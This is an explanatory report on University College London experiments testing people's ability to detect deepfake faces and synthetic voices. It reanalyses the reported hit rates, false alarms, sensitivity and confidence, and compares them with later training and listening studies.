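# University College London's experiments on whether people can detect deepfakes

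## The 2020 crime ranking and the question it raised

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording generated by machine learning that passes for real. It may show a person who does not exist or copy a living person's voice. Researchers at University College London (UCL) published two experiments on whether ordinary people can spot deepfakes. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed pictures of faces to 280 people, who labelled about 62% of them correctly. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played speech to 529 people, and those who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes. Random guessing would score about 50%. Brief training helped little in either experiment.

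Both experiments followed from an exercise in crime forecasting that UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime had helped to run a few years earlier.

### Thirty-one people rank eighteen crimes

The Dawes Centre belongs to UCL's Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Shane D. Johnson*, a profile of the centre's director. The Criminal Justice Alliance's *Charitable trust funding in the justice sector* records that a charitable trust was instrumental in setting it up. The centre focuses on crime that new technology may make possible. University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the press release that announced the ranking, states that the centre aims to warn policymakers early enough to act before a new "crime harvest" comes in.

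The ranking came out of a two-day workshop in February 2019. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics, 10 came from the public sector (the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre among them) and 7 from private companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead. Working in six small groups, they judged each possible crime on four scales:

- harm to victims or to society
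- profit to the criminal, which could mean money but also terror or a ruined reputation
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime would be with the technology available
- defeatability, on which a high score meant that the crime would be hard to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

Each group had a grid for each scale and placed the crimes on it as sticky notes. The grid had room for only one crime at either extreme and for four in the middle, so a group could not call everything terrible. The organisers turned the columns into scores from −3 to +3, averaged across groups, standardised the results and combined them:

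severity = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

Because the ranking uses the smaller of the two sums, a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. A devastating attack that nobody could carry out scores low, and so does an easy one that hurts hardly anybody.

The delegates rated eighteen crimes, and audio and video impersonation came top, with high scores on all four scales. Its lowest score was for profit, because the delegates expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. The other crimes in the top group were the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, phishing messages tailored to the victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. As examples of impersonation, the delegates imagined a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to get at an elderly parent's savings, talking their way into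 a secure system by phone, or faking footage of a politician.

The ranking should carry little weight as a forecast. It reflects the opinions of 31 people, most of them based in Britain, at a time when fake news was in the headlines. The organisers called the results speculative and were unsure how to weigh the four scales against each other. The ranking matters here mainly because of an argument that came with it.

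Researchers had had some success in building software that detects impersonation, but the organisers argued that this success might not last as the fakes improved. Fake material also spreads by many routes that nobody controls, so changes in how citizens behave might be the only effective defence. But the organisers thought it would be harmful if people responded by distrusting everything they see, because genuine evidence would then be easier to dismiss in a courtroom or an election.

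Doubts about software seem to apply less broadly now than in 2020. The University of Florida (2026) reported that detection tools may outperform unaided people on still images, while people keep an advantage on video. The point about uncontrolled routes is harder to answer, since a detector cannot help people who do not have one on their phones.

If the defence against deepfakes is to rest on citizens, someone has to test whether citizens can detect them, because a ranking by 31 experts cannot show that. Bray and colleagues started from the argument about citizen behaviour and tested whether people can tell a deepfake face from a real one, whether cheap advice of the kind a bank or police force could put on a web page makes them better at it, and whether they know when they are guessing. Mai and colleagues, who also cited the ranking, asked about voices.

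### Who ran the experiments and who paid

Sergi Bray, then a doctoral student, ran the face experiment with Shane Johnson, also of UCL's Department of Security and Crime Science, and Bennett Kleinberg of Tilburg University. Kimberly Mai ran the speech experiment with Bray, Toby Davies and Lewis Griffin, all of UCL. Griffin had also helped to organise the workshop behind the ranking and had designed its rating analysis.

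Mai and Bray both had support from the Dawes Centre for the speech experiment, as well as grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. For the face experiment, the only funding Bray and colleagues declared in their preprint was an EPSRC grant that supports UCL's doctoral training centre in cybersecurity. Johnson, who co-wrote the preprint, directs the Dawes Centre and co-directs that doctoral centre, according to CREST's *Shane Johnson*.

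Bray later mapped how face-swapped sexual deepfakes spread on the open web, and found over 100,000 videos targeting more than 4,000 well-known people. According to the University of Kent's *Sergi Bray*, most of that trade is copying, and police could disrupt it most by focusing on the very few skilled people who make the material.

### What it means to be good at spotting fakes

"People caught 73% of the fakes" sounds like a measure of skill. By itself it isn't one, and an invented example shows why.

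Suppose someone looks at 200 pictures, 100 real and 100 fake. She calls 60 of the fakes and 30 of the real pictures fake. Her **hit rate**, the share of fakes she catches, is 60%. Her **false alarm rate**, the share of real pictures she wrongly calls fake, is 30%. Her **overall accuracy**, the share of all 200 pictures she gets right, is 65% (60 fakes plus 70 real pictures).

Now she reads an alarming article about deepfakes and does the test again with fresh pictures. This time she catches 70 fakes, but she also calls 40 real pictures fake. She gets 70 fakes and 60 real pictures right, so her accuracy is still 65%. She catches more fakes because she says "fake" more often, but she is no better at telling them from real pictures.

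Psychologists separate these two things with a simple model. Each picture gives the viewer some degree of suspicion. Fakes give more of it on average, but the two sets of pictures overlap, so that on a graph they form two bell curves side by side. The viewer says "fake" whenever her suspicion passes some threshold. **Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

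d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253 and 70% becomes 0.524, while 40% becomes −0.253 and 30% becomes −0.524. Her d′ is 0.253 + 0.524, or 0.78, before the article and 0.524 + 0.253, also 0.78, after it. A d′ of zero would mean she could not tell fakes from real pictures at all.

The article changed her threshold, or **response bias**, which is a general readiness to answer "fake" or "real". A common measure of it is c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. It is positive for someone who leans towards "real" and negative for someone who leans towards "fake".

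If she becomes even more suspicious and catches 95 of the 100 fakes, but is no better at telling fakes from real pictures, she will also flag about 81 of the 100 real ones.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy | d′ | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the article | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After the article | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Very suspicious | 95% | 81% | 57% | 0.77 | −1.26 |

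In the last row, she catches nearly every fake but judges fewer pictures correctly overall than when she started. The workshop's organisers also worried about this harm, that the public would catch more fakes by believing less of everything.

Another measure, the **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold), is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. It requires a finer answer than "real" or "fake", such as a rating of how sure the person is. With 100 fakes and 100 real items, there are 10,000 possible pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the fake scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If the woman's suspicion follows the bell curves above, her AUROC is about 71% in all three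 rows, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. That makes it useful for comparing people with detection software, which produces scores rather than "real" or "fake" answers.

### What researchers knew by 2022

Bray and colleagues found three earlier studies of people judging still deepfake faces. The most informative was by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, who used StyleGAN2, the image generator that the UCL team would also use. In their first experiment, 315 people read only a definition of a synthetic face, then each judged 128 faces from a pool of 400 real and 400 fake ones. They were right 48.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In a second experiment, 219 other people got a short tutorial on the flaws that image generators leave behind, and were told after each answer whether it was correct. They were right 59.0% of the time.

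Bray and colleagues explain that the 11-point difference can't be read as a gain from training. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start. The second group also received both a tutorial and feedback, and the design could not separate their effects.

Nightingale and Farid picked the pictures by hand, keeping faces with plain backgrounds and throwing out fakes with obvious flaws. The tutorial may therefore have taught people to look for flaws that this selection had removed.

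Whether hand-picking the fakes is a fault depends on the kind of criminal, so the UCL team's objection to it seems only partly right. Nightingale and Farid reasoned that an attacker would discard the bad fakes too. Bray and colleagues answered that sorting takes effort, and that deepfakes are especially dangerous because thousands of images can be made and used unsorted. That is a fair reply for someone running thousands of fake accounts, but a fraudster who needs a single profile photograph can surely spare a minute to choose a good one. The two kinds of study ought to give different numbers, because hand-picked fakes represent what that fraudster would use and unsorted ones represent what the bulk operator would use.

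The other two face studies also had weaknesses. In one, 20 people looked through 20,000 labelled examples and then judged 1,000 new faces, at about five seconds each. Their accuracy ran from 64% to 79% depending on the generator, but the participants were few and quite possibly tired, so the results are weak evidence. In the other, 176 participants saw a real face and a fake one together and had to pick the fake. They were right 49.1% of the time, and replacing the backgrounds with solid black did not help a second group. The UCL researchers thought this task was a poor model of fraud, because people on a dating site don't get a real face alongside for comparison.

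The results for video were less clear. Across eight studies, the share of deepfakes that people detected ranged from 23% to 87%. Four studies had fewer than 60 participants, four seem to have recruited from computer science courses, and four tested deepfakes made with the researchers' own method.

The video study that Bray and colleagues trusted most was *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021). Its participants labelled 57.6% of clips correctly. One group had first read about the damage deepfakes can do and another could earn money for right answers, but neither did better than the rest. The UCL researchers still faulted the study because its clips were the most convincing in their source collection and only one group had extra reading to do.

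Participants called 67% of the clips authentic, although the instructions had told them to expect half. If half the clips were fake, that figure and the 57.6% accuracy imply that participants detected about 40% of the fakes and mistook about 25% of the authentic clips for fakes, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4. They could tell the two apart slightly, but were strongly biased towards calling clips authentic. Their average confidence was between 74% and 83% on every clip, including those that most people got wrong.

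## The face experiment: advice made people more suspicious

Bray and colleagues designed their experiment to show whether advice helps, which the earlier studies of still faces could not. They recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and assigned them at random to four groups:

- 72 people got no help. They ranked greeting and thank-you messages instead, so that they too had done a task before the test.
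- 65 people looked through 20 labelled deepfakes, which the researchers called familiarisation.
- 82 people read a list of ten tell-tale signs of a generated face, each with a short description and two example pictures.
- 61 people read the same list and also saw the names of the signs under every picture during the test.

Three of the signs were earrings, glasses and facial hair that didn't match on both sides of the face. Three more were nonsensical accessories, strange fabric and oddly constructed clothes. The other four were background colours that bled into the person, impossible locations, warped faces on companions and garbled text. The researchers warned that a fake might show none of these signs, and told people to expect a quiz on the list so that they would read it properly.

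Everyone then judged 20 pictures, one at a time, as "AI-generated" or "real". For each picture, they rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, wrote down their reasoning and clicked on the parts of the face that had influenced them. The top half of performers earned a 50% bonus. People spent an average of 78 seconds on each picture, so haste doesn't explain their mistakes.

The pictures were chosen at random from a pool of 50 real photographs and 50 StyleGAN2 faces, and participants did not know the proportion. The real photographs came from a collection of portraits posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN2 was trained on the same collection, so the real and fake pictures had a similar style.

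Bray and colleagues used the fakes as the generator produced them, without removing the flawed ones. At the time, a public website posted a new StyleGAN2 face every two seconds, so anyone could collect thousands without skill or special equipment. The results suggest that someone who wants faces in bulk needn't remove the bad ones, because participants who got no help accepted 48% of the unsorted fakes as real. These participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, and they saw them at 720 pixels across, whereas Instagram, for instance, limited profile pictures to 110.

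### More fakes caught, more real photographs rejected

Participants labelled 62.18% of the pictures correctly. Every group did better than guessing, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. *Is this real?*, a later paper on deepfake detection by people and machines, lists four studies of still faces in which people did no better than guessing, so 62% is a fairly good score for this kind of test.

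The differences between groups are clearer once accuracy on fakes and accuracy on real photographs are separate:

| Group | Fakes caught | Real photographs accepted | Overall accuracy | d′ | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.75% | 68.40% | 59.65% | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| 20 labelled fakes | 62.01% | 59.63% | 60.54% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| One-time advice | 62.25% | 65.77% | 64.15% | 0.72 | +0.05 |
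| Advice with reminders | 69.10% | 60.49% | 64.26% | 0.77 | −0.12 |

The percentages come from Bray and colleagues' paper. The last two columns are this report's rough calculation from those percentages, treating each group as if it were one person.

People who got reminders caught 17 more fakes in every hundred than people who got no help, but they also rejected 8 more real photographs in every hundred. The unaided group had a hit rate of 51.75% and a false alarm rate of 31.60%, which give a d′ of 0.04 + 0.48, or 0.52. The reminders group's rates of 69.10% and 39.51% give 0.50 + 0.27, or 0.77. The bias moved from favouring "real" to slightly favouring "fake".

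On these averages, roughly half of the reminders group's 17-point gain on fakes came from suspicion, and the other half may have come from getting better at telling fakes from real photographs. If the unaided people had been suspicious enough to reject as many real photographs as the reminders group did, but no better at telling the two apart, they would have caught about 60% of the fakes, compared with the reminders group's 69%.

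Looking at labelled fakes seems to have made people more suspicious but hardly better at telling fakes from real photographs, since d′ barely changed. People given one-time advice had a higher d′ and were only slightly less accurate on real photographs. Adding the reminders mostly made people say "fake" more often.

The unaided people were too trusting, so some extra suspicion was arguably a correction. Participants in all four groups saw about ten fakes among their 20 pictures, but the unaided people called an average of only 8.4 fake, while the other groups averaged between 9.7 and 10.9.

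The gain in discrimination may be due to chance. Bray and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and tested whether the four groups differed. The test statistic was 2.46, below the threshold for significance of about 2.64. But this was a test for any difference among the four groups, so it was less sensitive than a direct comparison between reminders and no help. The researchers had also chosen their sample size to detect moderate effects, so they would probably have missed small ones.

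They argued that this hardly matters, because a gain of, say, 2 percentage points would be of little use to policymakers. But that argument seems to overlook larger gains, which the experiment doesn't rule out. The reminders group scored 4.6 points higher overall than the unaided group, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +9.8 points. A gain of nearly ten points from a free web page would be well worth having.

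### Good signs and bad ones

Some of the ten signs were much more useful than others. When people gave mismatched earrings as a reason for saying "fake", they were right about eight times for every false alarm. The ratio was about five to one for strange fabric, four to one for mismatched glasses, and two to one for background colours bleeding into the person. People most often cited accessories that make no sense, but when they did, they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

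People who had read the advice used the four good signs in only 27% of their answers, probably because many faces have no earrings or glasses to compare. A forger could also edit out a mismatched earring or discard the picture. A shorter list without the accessories might have caused fewer false alarms, but Bray and colleagues tested only the full list.

### Did people know when they were guessing?

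Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 30% to 85%, and was below 50% for about one picture in five. People's confidence hardly reflected these differences. It averaged 6.8 overall and at least 5.8 for every picture.

Bray and colleagues describe confidence as "unrelated to accuracy" in the abstract, and they kept that wording when the *Journal of Cybersecurity* published the paper in 2023. The results in the preprint are less clear-cut. Confident people were no more accurate than hesitant ones, but the pictures that people judged more confidently tended to be the ones they got right, with a correlation of 0.33.

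People also tended to be slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The researchers measured this with a statistic called gamma, which compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, leaving out ties in confidence. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the person was surer of the right answer, minus the share in which they were surer of the wrong one. It averaged 0.06 without help, which is indistinguishable from zero, but 0.13 after familiarisation, 0.21 after one-time advice and 0.14 with reminders, all statistically significant. A gamma of 0.21 means that people were surer of the right answer in about 60% of such pairs. "Weakly related" would have been accurate, though a link that weak is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a photograph.

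For the 82 people who got one-time advice, the preprint reports a correlation of −0.51 between confidence and accuracy, with a p-value above 0.7. These numbers can't both be right, because a correlation of −0.51 in a group that size would be highly significant. A p-value above 0.7 would mean the correlation was within about 0.04 of zero. Bray and colleagues describe all of these correlations as non-significant, so the −0.51 is presumably a misprint.

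Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in a much larger test with newer pictures. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave 1,664 people an online quiz with real photographs and portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People who rated themselves better at detecting AI pictures tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users. Average accuracy was 85.2%, so perhaps people judge their own ability better when the task is easier. But the participants had chosen to take a quiz that was spreading on social media, so they may not be typical.

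The average age in the UCL sample was 26, and Bray and colleagues expected older people to do worse. In the quiz Kim and Kim reported on, accuracy did fall with age, by about 0.6 percentage points per year on phones, or 24 points between 25 and 65, and by 0.2 points per year on computers.

### Later attempts at training

Since the UCL experiment, researchers have tried more thorough training than a list of signs. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman, Meier and colleagues had 184 people judge 16 pictures. A randomly chosen group then learned to inspect a face region by region and look for typical flaws, while the rest could take a five-minute coffee break. Afterwards, everyone judged 16 more pictures.

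In the second half, the trained group caught 79% of the fakes, against 58% for the untrained group, but accepted only 63% of the real photographs as real, against 78%. Overall accuracy was 71.1% with training and 68.3% without, which was not a significant difference. The same calculation as before gives a d′ of about 1.15 with training and 0.99 without, and a bias of −0.24 with training and +0.29 without. Training mostly made people more suspicious, much as advice did in the UCL experiment.

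Besides making people more suspicious, the training probably helped them recognise the difficult fakes. Half of the fakes came from a tool built on StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. In the second half of the experiment, people without training caught 93% of the diffusion fakes but only 24% of the StyleGAN2 ones. With training, they caught 63% of the StyleGAN2 fakes, while extra suspicion alone would have brought them to about 40%. This result depends on just four pictures, and Rehman and colleagues caution against firm conclusions from so few.

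*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can help people tell real pictures from generated ones. The researchers randomly assigned 524 people to one of five image generators and one of two lessons. The general lesson covered the flaws of all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The specific lesson was shorter and covered only the generator whose pictures the person would judge. After every practice question, people saw an explanation of the right answer.

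Both lessons helped people catch more fakes, but the general one also made them reject more real photographs for three of the five generators. The specific lesson did not significantly reduce accuracy on real photographs for any generator, so it made people better at telling real faces from fake ones. On single portraits made with GPT-5, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.9% after the specific lesson, but only from 75.1% to 75.7% after the general one.

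Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice might account for part of the improvement. That part was probably small, since the untrained people in Rehman and colleagues' experiment went only from 68.1% to 68.3% between the two halves. Practice also can't easily explain why one lesson worked better than the other, because people were assigned to the lessons at random. The benefit also seems to last. When 342 people came back five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

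Outside an experiment, nobody knows which generator made a suspicious photograph, so advice for the public has to be general. The general lesson was the one that made people less accurate at judging real faces.

### Newer generators and exceptional observers

Results so far only partly support Bray and colleagues' reason for testing StyleGAN2, which was that people who missed its visible flaws would surely struggle with later generators. Of the five generators that Guo and colleagues tested, StyleGAN2 was the hardest to spot. Before training, people judged about 57% of single pictures correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, but almost 90% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model released in 2024. Guo and colleagues think the newer programs' pictures have an overly polished, idealised look, which is easier to notice than a badly drawn earring.

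This may not hold for every kind of picture. ChatGPT's images of celebrities can be much harder to spot (*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*).

Scores also depend on which fakes researchers choose to show. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, and kept only faces that weren't obstructed by hats, glasses or hands. Ordinary people without training caught 31% of these fakes and had a d′ of −0.49, which means they called the fakes real more often than they called the real photographs real. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, untrained people scored 65% with faces from the same generator. One likely reason for the gap is that glasses are among the things StyleGAN3 draws worst, so excluding them removed a clue.

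Gray and colleagues were mainly interested in super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Earlier work had suggested that this ability also helps them spot fakes. In *Too good to be true*, James Dunn of the University of New South Wales and colleagues compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers and found the super-recognisers 7% better. They seemed to notice that generated faces are unusually average, with symmetrical, typical features. Gilbert (2026), in the university's account of the research, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that the researchers had screened out obvious flaws and that ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance but remained confident.

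Gray and colleagues then gave other super-recognisers and ordinary people five minutes of training, with examples of flaws and a short practice round with feedback. Super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it. Ordinary people had a d′ of −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, so training brought them only up to the level of guessing. Both groups also lost their bias towards answering "real".

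In a second test, participants saw a real and a fake face side by side and had to pick the fake, so being more inclined to say "fake" could not help them. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Ordinary people were right 48% of the time with training and 42% without.

These gains look like a better ability to tell real faces from fake ones, but the trained and untrained people were separate samples, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Bray and colleagues had criticised the same weakness in Nightingale and Farid's work. Gray and colleagues also make the UCL advice look more effective than it was. They compare roughly 60% accuracy for the groups that got help with 51% for the unaided group, but the 51% is that group's score on fakes alone. Its overall accuracy was also about 60%.

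## The speech experiment: what the 73% figure means

The best-known number from the speech experiment, 73%, also measures accuracy on fakes alone. Mai and colleagues put it in their abstract without the accuracy on real clips, which was lower. They also gave some participants an easier task, on which people scored much higher.

The researchers recruited 281 people through Prolific for an English version and 248 for a Mandarin one. For each language, they used recordings from a public dataset of one woman reading aloud. They made the fakes with VITS, a text-to-speech model that turns written sentences directly into audio, using copies already trained on the same woman's voice. Each version had 50 sentences, with a real and a fake recording of every one, so listeners could not identify a fake by its words or speaker. None of these sentences were in VITS's training data, because it might otherwise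 have reproduced the original recordings too closely.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two tasks. In the single-item task, people heard 20 clips one at a time, about half of them fake, and labelled each real or fake. In the paired task, people heard the real and fake versions of 20 sentences and picked the fake each time. In both tasks, about half the people first listened to five clips labelled as fake. The rest listed uses for synthetic speech and said whether they thought it would be good for society.

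The clips lasted between 2 and 11 seconds, and people could replay them as often as they liked. They rated their confidence and explained each answer, but didn't find out whether they were right. The top half of performers earned a £1 bonus.

### One clip or two

These are the results of the single-item task, for both languages together:

| | Judged fake | Judged real | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
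| Fake clips | 1,841 | 681 | 73.0% |
| Real clips | 837 | 1,761 | 67.78% |
| All clips | 2,678 | 2,442 | 70.35% |

The 73% hit rate came with a 32% false alarm rate. The same rough calculation as for the faces gives a d′ of 1.07 and a bias of −0.08. The unaided group in the face experiment had a d′ of about 0.52, so people were better at telling real from fake with these voices than with those faces.

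Mai and colleagues suspected that many of the false alarms occurred because the instructions had told people to expect deepfakes, which made them wary. This wariness seems to explain only a small share of the false alarms, because someone with the same d′ and no bias toward either answer would still have labelled about 30% of the real clips as fake.

In the paired task, people picked the fake 85.59% of the time. Two clips give a listener more information than one, so some improvement was likely. Under the bell-curve model, a d′ of 1.07 should produce about 78% correct answers in pairs. The rest of the improvement probably came from hearing the same sentence twice, which lets people compare the two versions word by word. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who gets a suspicious call is unlikely to have a real recording of the same words.

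### Effort, practice and cues

People who replayed the clips more often did no better, and those who spent longer on the whole task did hardly any better. People also did not improve between the first clip and the twentieth.

Practice did seem to help when people learned the right answers. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) studied an online game that revealed the answer after every clip. Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to about 80%, then levelled off.

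The explanations people gave in the UCL experiment suggest why they didn't improve by themselves. They mentioned pauses, intonation, pronunciation and speed, or just said that a voice sounded natural or robotic. English speakers referred more to breathing, and Mandarin speakers to cadence and fluency, but in both languages people mentioned the same things whether they were right or wrong.

### A score that mixes accuracy with confidence

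To measure the effects of familiarisation, language and clip length, Mai and colleagues didn't use plain accuracy. They gave every answer a score that also depended on confidence, which people had rated from 0 to 9:

1. Convert the rating into a degree of belief between 50% and 100%, so that 0 becomes 50%, 9 becomes 100% and 7 becomes about 89%.
2. If the answer is right, the score is the belief. A right answer with a rating of 7 scores 89.
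3. If the answer is wrong, the score is 100 minus the belief. A wrong answer with a rating of 7 scores 11.

An admitted guess scores 50 either way. Confidence raises the score of a right answer and lowers the score of a wrong one.

Familiarisation with five examples raised this score by 3.84 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.2. The gain was almost the same in both tasks. The AUROC in the single-item task also rose only slightly, from 73.83% to 75.54%.

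Other attempts to train listeners have had modest results too. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a short course for undergraduates on cues such as pitch, pauses and breath. The course mainly helped them with clips they had been unsure about. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't improve their judgements.

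Mandarin-speaking participants scored 1.79 points higher than English-speaking participants, which could easily be chance. The experiment used only one woman's voice per language, so it couldn't separate the effect of the language from that of the voice, and another pair of voices might have given a different result.

Mai and colleagues call the effect of clip length negligible. That is fair for the single-item task, where each extra second added 0.375 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the paired task, each extra second added 1.17 points, or about 10 points between the shortest and longest clips.

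### Why 52.31% does not mean "near chance"

Mai and colleagues also write that familiarised listeners' accuracy in the single-item task was only "slightly above chance (52.31%)", which seems to contradict the 70% in the table.

The 52.31% isn't a share of right answers. It is the confidence-weighted score that their regression predicts for an English-speaking listener who has heard the five examples and is judging a clip of average length, 5.76 seconds:

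46.394 + 3.758 + 0.375 × 5.76 = 52.31

The effect of familiarisation in this task is 3.758. Without familiarisation, the predicted score is about 48.6, which is worse than if the listener had said they were guessing every time.

A score that low is very hard to reconcile with 70% right answers. Suppose someone gets 14 of 20 clips right and always gives a confidence rating of 5. Each right answer scores 77.8 and each wrong one 22.2, so the average is 61.1. More generally, for people who are right 70% of the time:

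average score = 50 + 0.7 × R − 0.3 × W

R is how far people's belief in their answer is above 50%, on average, when they are right, and W is the same measure when they are wrong. The average can fall below 50 only if W is more than 2.3 times R, which means people would have to be far surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

The reported AUROC of 74%, however, suggests that people were somewhat more confident when they were right. It would have been about 70% if everyone had given the same confidence rating throughout, and about 50% if people had been more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one.

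The paired task doesn't have this problem. The regression predicts a score of about 78 for English speakers without familiarisation, which is reasonable for people who are right 86% of the time. So the problem may be in the single-item scores. If it is, the regression also overstates the advantage of hearing pairs, which it estimates at 29.83 points, compared with 15 points in plain accuracy.

The same figures appear in Mai and colleagues' preprint and in the published article, and the inconsistency is unresolved. The counts of right and wrong answers are simple tallies, so they are easier to trust than the regression. This experiment is not good evidence that people are near chance at detecting fake voices. The size of the familiarisation effect also calls for some caution because it depends on the same scores, although the AUROC also indicates that the effect was small.

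### Conditions that a real listener would not have

Mai and colleagues list several ways their test differed from real life. VITS was already an older approach, and participants knew that some clips were fake, both of which probably made the test too easy. Speech synthesis has since improved so much that people in some listening tests rate synthetic speech as more natural than recordings of human speech, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026).

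About half the clips were fake, a far higher share than people encounter in daily life. The speaker was a stranger reading sentences without any context. Someone who knows a voice well might notice a poor imitation, or might be less suspicious of a friend's voice, but this experiment didn't test either possibility. University of York's *Michael Caine lends voice to York deepfake research* (2026) announced a study that uses the actor's licensed AI voice to test listeners with a speaker many of them know.

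### Are people losing trust in real voices?

The largest test of newer voices is a sequel to the 2021 game. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players on fakes from 138 systems, compared with 13 systems in the 2021 game.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips accepted | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
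| Bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The first two rows are the published results, and the last two are rough calculations from them.

The 71.2% is close to UCL's hit rate of 73%, but it is an average over old and new kinds of synthesis. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older family of systems that includes Tacotron 2, but 65.9% of those from systems that generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI. (Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI as well as with the Fraunhofer research institute AISEC.) Newer systems were not always more convincing, since players caught 76.8% of the fakes from flow-matching models, another recent type.

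Müller and Choong argue instead that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have come to distrust real speech. Their evidence is that average accuracy barely changed on fakes but fell by 8.6 points on real clips.

Most of the change looks like a loss of sensitivity, with a small shift towards answering "fake". If players had become more suspicious but were still as good at telling real from fake, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%.

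Even that small shift may come from differences between the two games. In 2021, all the real clips came from one benchmark, ASVspoof 2019. In 2026, they came from three other collections, and some of those recordings may sound less natural. Players were self-selected both times, but Müller and Choong included anyone who had played five rounds, whereas the 2021 analysis included only those who had played ten. Beginners do worse. In 2026, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% after the fifteenth.

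The 2026 game also seems to have included more fakes than real clips. Müller and Choong describe an even chance of each, but an even split would have given an overall accuracy of about 67.7%, and they report 68.7%. Their percentages are consistent only if about 65% of the judgements were of fakes. Players saw the right answer after every round, so some may have learned that "fake" was more likely to be correct.

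People's trust in a real voice also depends on which fakes they hear alongside it. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 real recordings to two groups of 50 people. One group also heard AI voices that didn't copy any particular person, and judged the real recordings to be human 81% of the time. The other group also heard clones of the real speakers, and judged the real recordings to be human only 62% of the time. This gap is larger than the drop between 2021 and 2026, and a change in public attitudes can't explain it because both groups were tested on the same day in October 2024.

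Growing distrust is still plausible. In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in MINDSET* (2025), listeners answered "human" less often after reading that AI can produce Scottish accents and dialects, but a plain warning about deception had no measurable effect. People have presumably learned a lot about AI voices since 2021. To show that this has made them more suspicious, researchers would have to play the same clips to comparable people in different years.

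The public quiz in Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) uses clips from the same benchmark as the 2021 game. By July 2026, people had completed the quiz 1,681 times, with an average score of 69.8%, not far below the 72.8% in 2021. But Lancaster hasn't published separate scores for real and fake clips, so the published results can't show whether people have become more suspicious.

### Clones of particular people

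Lavan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI voices now sound more human than real ones. They found that AI voices don't, but that clones sound almost as human. Listeners had an average d′ of 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones, which is not significantly different from zero. When another 50 people heard all three kinds of voice together, they judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. Their d′ for the clones was 0.13. The published d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in this second test looks like an error, since rates of 72% and 39% imply about 0.9.

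Making these clones took only about four minutes of recordings per speaker and ElevenLabs' instant cloning, a cheap commercial tool. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) also reports a sensitivity of about zero, for recordings of scam calls.

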